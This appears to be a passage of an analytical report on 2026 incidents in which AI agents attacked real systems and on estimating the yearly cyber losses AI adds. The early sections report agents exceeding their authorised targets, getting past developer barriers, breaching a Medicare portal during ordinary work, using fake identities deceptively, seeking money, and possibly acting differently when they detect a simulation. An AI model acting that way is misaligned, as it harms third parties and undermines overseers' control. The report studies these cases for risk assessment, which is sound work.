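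AISI got the 29.2% figure under test conditions, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary tasks. AISI had again switched off the cyber filters, and the model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI acknowledges that Astra may also have behaved differently because it had spotted signs of a simulation.

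Another weakness of the comparison between models is that AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it couldn't finish such an attack.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be correct for their own set-ups, but AISI's result shows that Astra's 0% will not hold everywhere. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give an agent should plan for the worse figure.

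### Misconfigured tests or agents that overstepped

These incidents can be seen as badly run tests of systems that people had told to hack. Anthropic considers its own three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because its models were told to break into something and wrongly assured that they could not reach anything real. The software developer Simon Willison similarly wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the people who ran the test.

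Some experimental evidence supports this reading. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI's agents were also stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

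The other reading is that the agents went beyond their task in ways nobody foresaw, and that better-run tests would not fully prevent this. An agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", but continued. Other agents on the same message board refused to take part, so the instructions did not make the attack inevitable. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the fake identities its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent repeats.

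The first reading fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, except that Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that its target was real. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, since OpenAI had set up barriers and the agents worked to get past them. It hardly fits the Medicare case, because nobody had asked that agent to attack anything. The Medicare breach was the least harmful of these incidents. It is still the best evidence that an agent can overstep during ordinary work, though a single case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

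If test conditions explain nearly all of these incidents, developers can remove most of the danger by running their tests properly. Otherwise, the danger will grow as more companies give agents everyday jobs with internet access. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for the causes. Reading transcripts may not be enough, since noze reports that 7% of those examined in the Hugging Face investigation were spoofed.

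### What the incidents have cost

The victims' losses were almost certainly small. The cases above involve nine organisations: Hugging Face, the Modal customer, three in Anthropic's cases, three in Google's and the Australian government. Even if each had spent $10 million on investigation and repair, which is implausibly high for most of them, the total would be $90 million.

The developers may have lost more. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to security work and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. It restarted its large training run on August 28 but wrote shortly afterwards that it was still holding back some smaller runs.

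Suppose a paused training run ties up computers that cost $30 million a week. A six-week pause would waste $180 million, or $60 million if the company found other work for two thirds of the machines. A delayed product could cost far more. If a model would have brought in $500 million a month, releasing it two months late would postpone $1 billion in sales, though customers who keep paying for the older model would make up much of that.

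OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Punto Informatico attributes the decision to this kind of behaviour. But GPT-6 Astra remained on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI probably lost much less revenue than the suspended launch would suggest. Some of the spending also bought lasting improvements in security, as Equifax's did after its breach. If these incidents caused a very large loss, it most likely came from paused work, but losses of that kind are the hardest to count and the least like damage.

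### What would make such an incident cost a billion dollars

The agents reached a platform for sharing AI models, a statistics portal and some company databases. Stopping production at a large manufacturer would cost much more. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about $2.5 billion over 35 days, or about $71 million a day. At that rate, a similar stoppage would cost $1 billion in two weeks.

An agent could cause a stoppage without trying to. On July 4, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic to one of the company's own internal services that it failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is reassuring about its aim but doesn't rule out accidental damage.

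An agent could also take money to get past an obstacle in its task. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to publish its package, and it tried several ways to get the small amount of money to pay for one, but failed. An agent that faced a more expensive obstacle and had access to a payment system could take much more.

**Wider spread.** Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems in roughly an hour before the public registry's security systems removed it. At $8,700 per machine, the cost that Halstead and Righetti assumed for WannaCry, a loss of $1 billion would take

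$1 billion ÷ $8,700 ≈ 115,000 machines

or nearly 8,000 times as many. A new package that nobody uses is unlikely to spread that far. A popular program could, because its users install updates automatically, and in AISI's tests an agent tried to alter a program that people already used. Most of the machines would also have to suffer real damage, whereas several of the 15 seem to have been automatic scanners.

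**Slower discovery.** The delays in these cases varied a great deal.

| Case | Intrusion or activity began | Affected organisation or operator learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | 2 days |
| AISI's tests | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10 | 84 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | April | July 27 at the earliest | About 3 to 4 months |

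A long delay in reporting a breach does little harm if the agent looks at a few files and leaves, as in the Medicare case, but it becomes expensive if the damage accumulates. An agent that corrupted payment records and caused $12 million in losses a day would cause just over $1 billion in losses in 84 days, the length of time the Medicare breach went unreported.

Developers can probably shorten these delays more easily than they can predict which targets an agent will reach. OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring had covered the ExploitGym runs, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Victims can't rely on such monitoring, because the developer still has to recognise what its agents have done and then tell the victims. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in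 Canberra too, so delays can also occur after a warning reaches the victim.

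## Estimating the yearly loss

The costs above are for single events and campaigns. Estimating a yearly loss also requires judging how often such events will happen, including some that have never happened before. The estimates below cover only deliberate attacks, so any losses from accidents would add to them.

### How the calculation works

For attacks, the expected annual loss is

sum over kinds of attack of (attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success)

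In this invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 50 cyberattacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million.

| | Groups | Attempts each | Chance of success | Successes a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 100 | 50 | 2% | 100 | $500 million |
| Attackers use AI | 100 | 100 | 3% | 300 | $1.5 billion |
| Attackers and defenders use AI | 100 | 100 | 2% | 200 | $1 billion |

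AI lets the groups make twice as many attempts and raises their chance of success by half, so the loss triples from $500 million to $1.5 billion. The defenders' AI then cuts the chance of success by a third, which brings the loss down to $1 billion. AI has therefore added $1 billion if we count only the attackers' use of it, or $500 million if we also count the defenders' use.

A 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $100 billion adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, as much as all the ordinary attacks together. But there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain no such attack. If the true chance were 0.1%, such attacks would add only $100 million a year, and if it were 3%, they would add $3 billion. Ten years without one are likely in either case, so a decade of records hardly helps to tell which estimate is right.

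The formula also treats its terms as independent, which they aren't. A profitable kind of attack attracts more attackers, and heavy losses make victims spend more on security.

### From test scores to probabilities

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine models that use this formula. The attacks they cover range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state's best hackers stealing aircraft designs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* works out one model in full, for ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack firms with yearly revenue of $10–50 million.

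The researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations. They estimated that about 10 of these are ten-person gangs that attack firms of this size, both steal and encrypt the data, and get in through software flaws. Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, four fifths of it for recovery rather than ransom.

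To succeed, a gang has to complete every step of the attack. The model has nine steps at which it could fail, and the combined chance of success is 6.4%. (Nine steps with a 74% chance each would give about the same result.) Without AI, the expected loss is therefore

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Even this starting point is very uncertain. The researchers' ranges are 1 to 40 for the number of gangs and 75 to 500 for attempts.

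To account for AI, the researchers used two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. They then asked security experts questions such as how likely this gang would be to get into this firm's network with an AI model that could solve every task up to a given one in the ranking. They used the answers to convert a benchmark score into a probability for each step, and into numbers of gangs, attempts and dollars. A computer then drew many values from each expert's range and multiplied them to produce a range for the total.

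The weak point is the link between benchmark tasks and real attacks. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI deceives people, but the largest increase in any of the nine risk models was for email fraud by amateurs. In the ransomware model, the size of the ransom depends on a Cybench score because some Cybench tasks involve encryption. The researchers doubt that ransoms have much to do with either benchmark.

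### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI asked 43 security experts to take part, and nine agreed. They gave estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller firms. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the work. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

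The researchers could compare the simulated and human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these terms, the human experts' estimates could imply an increase in total loss more than ten times as large.

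The simulated experts' most likely values for this model included the following. The success rates come from multiplying their values for the nine steps.

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

If attempts stayed at 200 per gang and harm at $0.8 million, the expected loss would be about $210 million with the AI of late 2025 and $400 million with the stronger AI. These figures are rough because multiplying the most likely values ignores how lopsided the ranges are. By the simulated experts' estimates, the AI of late 2025 doubled the loss and the stronger AI quadrupled it. The human experts expected a far larger increase.

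It's hard to say which group was closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities, and one gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the value for attackers without AI. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model. Eight of the nine risk models nevertheless rely only on the simulated experts.

### What the nine models found

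In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. No single term of the formula explained most of the increase across the models. More gangs would attack smaller firms, but the number attacking large ones would change little. This fits the argument that cheap labour matters most for targets that weren't worth attacking before.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of the change. The simulated experts expected more attempts to attract the police and require more equipment than the attackers had. The Cairn campaign suggests they were wrong. One hacker directed attempts on some 1,200 websites in about three weeks. That is roughly 20,000 a year, 100 times the model's figure for a gang of ten. A break-in at a web shop takes less work than a complete ransomware attack, so the comparison exaggerates the error, but probably not by a factor of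 100.

AI lowered the expected loss in only two of the models, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. According to the simulated experts, the AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. Because the terms in each model are multiplied together, a 10% fall in each of four terms lowers the total by 34%.

Part of the decrease came from the method. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates an average as

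(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely number of gangs without AI is 10, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 40, with an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert says the most likely number with AI is still 10, but gives a range of 7 to 13, the average falls to 10. The expected loss then drops by about a quarter, even though the expert's most likely number didn't change. The researchers found that the simulated experts often gave such narrow ranges. The result for espionage therefore deserves little weight, especially since Vapor Panda used AI agents against more than 200 organisations.

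SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers from its models, which it has not yet checked against real incidents. It compares the models to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents, the first in America to use probabilities. The regulator partly rejected that study's findings in 1979, but the study had correctly identified seemingly minor faults as the main danger. The Three Mile Island accident began with such faults that same year.

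A reader commenting on SaferAI's account argued that asking experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate. Experts can allow for attackers who rush into a profitable crime and defenders who respond to it, while the formula leaves both out. The researchers replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and make it clear where experts disagree. They conceded that fixed terms are probably the models' biggest weakness, and would like to use both methods. Using both seems right, because a large gap between the two answers would show that the formula had missed something.

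### An added $68 billion a year

SaferAI modelled nine narrow areas of cybercrime, whereas Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to cover all of it in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. To compare the thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards, they translated each company's wording into dollars of added harm a year.

They started from GovAI's estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and divided that total among ten kinds of attack. They chose the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm for each kind so that the total would be $500 billion. They then made assumptions about how many more attacks of each kind people would attempt, and how often those would succeed, if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Five of the ten kinds are shown here.

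| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Extra attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Fraudulent business emails | $85 billion | 300,000 | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | 50,000 | 30% | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeovers at large firms | $100 billion | 5,000 | 60% | $12 billion |
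| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $18 billion | 1.2 | 0.2% | $0.007 billion |
| All ten kinds | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60% comes from AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The researchers acknowledge that nearly all the other numbers are their own assumptions. The same assumptions give $13.6 billion of added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, and $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion.

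The total depends little on how capable the model is. A model that never completed The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from assuming that AI increases simple frauds and intrusions by 10–20%. That assumption is plausible, but the test provides no evidence for it.

A 60% success rate is also too high for real companies, since The Last Ones had weak security and nobody watching for intruders. Anterola and colleagues calculated the rate a second way, by multiplying the chances of success at each step in SaferAI's ransomware model, and got 8.4%. They did not resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

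Another assumption, however, lowers the estimate. The $67.9 billion counts only extra attacks, which assumes that AI doesn't help criminals who were already active. If their success rates rose to match those of the extra attacks in the six kinds of attack where AI improves the odds, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

The starting total is also somewhat too high for this purpose, because about $100 billion of GovAI's $500 billion is spending on defence. That spending is a cost of cybercrime, but it doesn't result from successful attacks. Dividing only the remaining $400 billion among the ten kinds would lower the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $54 billion.

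### What restricting access would achieve

Anterola and colleagues also estimated how the added harm would change with the way a company releases its model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, as an open-weight model | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
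| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to remove all but 1.5% of the harm from unrestricted public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

The figures for each kind of release are again assumptions. Doubling the harm for open-weight models is a guess, and no audit has shown that vetting customers removes more than 99% of the danger. The calculation is still useful because it shows auditors what to measure, such as how often criminals pass the vetting or how quickly someone steals a customer's account.

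The $1 billion limit resembles the one in California's SB 53, but the law's limit applies to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues use the figure only as a reference point for yearly totals. Most of their $67.9 billion would come from attacks that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each, too small to reach the law's limit.

Their proposed threshold does not rely on the dollar figures. Extra safeguards would begin once a model had completed The Last Ones at least once within 100 million tokens per run. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, the researchers also require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. But with their method, one success in any number of runs meets that condition. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%. They would need to set a higher minimum, such as 5%, to rule out a single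 lucky run.

### Counting the benefit to defenders

Both sets of models leave out the benefit of AI to defenders. SaferAI held defences constant, partly because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues set this benefit to zero in their main estimate, then tested what would happen if defenders' AI prevented part of the added harm from simple frauds and intrusions.

| Share of this harm prevented | Total added harm |
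|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.3 billion |

They conclude that public access would add far more than $1 billion even if defenders did very well. But this test lets defenders prevent only the harm that AI adds. A bank's AI system that blocks fraudulent payments will also block frauds that people would have committed without AI. If AI helped defenders prevent 12% of all cybercrime losses, old and new, it would save

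12% × $567.9 billion ≈ $68 billion

and cancel the entire increase. The published numbers therefore can't establish whether AI raises or lowers the yearly total.

Financial institutions and insurers also haven't settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *A Mythos moment*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), says that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* notes a growing view among others that AI may help defenders more.

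Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the period considered, since attackers tend to benefit sooner. An estimate of yearly losses should therefore assume a smaller benefit to defenders in the months after a new model comes out than several years later.

### Why insurers worry about bad years

An insurer sets a price for the coming year and can't change it until the policy ends. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* (2026) frames the problem as how wrong the insurer could be during those 12 months. CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it benefits when they doubt their old ones, but the question is a good one.

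Insurers have badly misjudged cyber losses before. Insured losses rose from $500 million in 2019 to at least $4 billion a year as ransomware spread, and insurers then raised prices sharply, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. An insurer that had kept basing its prices on 2019 losses would have collected about an eighth of what it needed. The society says insurers were nervous again in 2026, after reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

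An insurer can't plan from its average loss alone. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year out of 500. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same program, and that a flaw in the program hits either all of them or none. The expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion.

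Insurers call the build-up of linked claims "aggregation". Snape reports in *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* that Mythos Preview unsettled the insurance market even before many people could use it. A model that finds flaws in widely used software makes portfolios with linked claims more common, or at least makes insurers realise that they already have one.

AI may also change which customers are expensive to insure. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* (2026) argues that attackers now may do damage before a company can detect and contain them. The cost of a stoppage would then depend more on how fast the company can restore its systems, which is consistent with the stoppage formula. An insurer could respond by charging less to companies that regularly test their backups.

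Insurers' scenarios for the whole economy estimate what an attack would cost but not how likely it is in a given year, and the yearly formula needs both. Lloyd's estimated that one attack in its Bashe ransomware scenarios would cost $85–193 billion, and called the scenarios unlikely but plausible. If "unlikely" means a 1% chance each year, the $85 billion scenario adds $850 million to the expected annual loss, compared with $85 million if it means 0.1%.

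### How likely is one very large attack?

An expected loss of $67.9 billion a year could come from millions of small frauds or from one disaster every few years. The two most expensive kinds of attack in Anterola and colleagues' model show which they assumed.

| | Disruption of critical infrastructure | National-scale attack by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per success | $3 billion | $10 billion |
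| Successes a year without AI | 6 | 1.2 |
| Successes a year added by AI | 0.0024 | 0.00024 |

By these numbers, the world already suffers about seven attacks a year that cost at least $3 billion each. That estimate is far too high, because only a few attacks of this size, such as NotPetya and the attacks on Binance and Change Healthcare, have become known in the past ten years. Some espionage may cost as much and go unnoticed, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

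AI adds only about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 385 years or so. The researchers assumed that AI would mostly draw less skilled people into these attacks, and that almost all of their attempts would fail.

This result is sensitive to how much the cost of an attack varies. The model also includes attacks through a software supplier, which cost an average of $500 million each. In the model, AI adds 0.35 successful attacks of this kind a year. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, AI would add a billion-dollar attack about every 29 years, or a chance of about 3.5% a year.

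The forecasts in GovAI's survey on worms were much higher. The median forecaster estimated that the imagined advance in AI would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm by about 10 percentage points, and the median expert estimated about 29. These forecasts are higher mainly because the survey has AI giving many people an ability that only states are known to have, while the model by Anterola and colleagues has it adding a few attempts by people who mostly lack the other skills.

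Neither set of numbers can be used as a general forecast of a billion-dollar event caused by AI. The survey covers worms under a hypothetical advance, and the model covers only attacks that wouldn't have happened without AI. The model therefore excludes an attack that criminals could have carried out anyway but used AI to speed up, as may have happened at Binance. Such an attack might well count under California's law if the AI acted without meaningful human oversight.

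### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Dollars | Treatment of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukosiute and colleagues, 2026 | All cybercrime in a year | 500 billion (100 billion to 1 trillion) | Counts half of security spending as part of the cost |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025 | Ransomware by about ten gangs in a year, without AI | 102 million | Held constant |
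| Anterola and colleagues, 2026 | Harm added in a year by public access to a model like Mythos Preview | 67.9 billion (13.6–135.8 billion) | No benefit from AI in the main estimate |
| Halstead and Righetti, 2026 | Expected loss added in a year by an imagined advance, first major worm only | 1–10 billion | Better defences limit the damage from one worm |
| Lloyd's, 2019 | One ransomware attack, not a yearly figure | 85–193 billion | Backups fail in the worst case |

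Much of the spread is due to scope. The $102 million estimate covers about ten gangs without AI, while the $67.9 billion estimate covers the world's cybercrime with AI, so they aren't low and high estimates of the same loss.

Some of the gap remains when the estimates cover similar attacks. SaferAI's researchers estimated that the ten gangs in their study contain about 100 of the some 3,000 people who carry out ransomware attacks. Multiplying the gangs' damage by 30 gives roughly $3 billion a year for all 3,000. Anterola and colleagues put ransomware against small firms alone at $55 billion, about 18 times as much. SaferAI built its figure up from counts of criminals, surveys of victims and records of payments, and found that the implied ransoms were close to the $813 million that criminals are known to have received in 2024. The $55 billion is a share of a total chosen in advance. SaferAI's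 figure is therefore better for this kind of attack, though it may miss victims who never report.

Better data could narrow these differences. Insurance claims would help show what a typical attack costs, and surveys of random samples of firms would show how many attacks succeed. The reports that developers must now file under California's law could add cases in which AI is known to have played a part. Researchers could also compare predictions made in late 2025 with the campaigns of autumn 2026, starting with the number of attempts.

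Other differences come from assumptions that more records of past attacks won't settle soon. Assuming that existing criminals benefit from AI raises the estimate from $67.9 billion to $164 billion, while assuming that defenders prevent 12% of all losses reduces the net increase to zero. The chance of an attack far larger than any so far matters at least as much, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it. Until researchers agree on how to treat all three, any single figure for what AI adds to yearly losses will depend mostly on the assumptions chosen.
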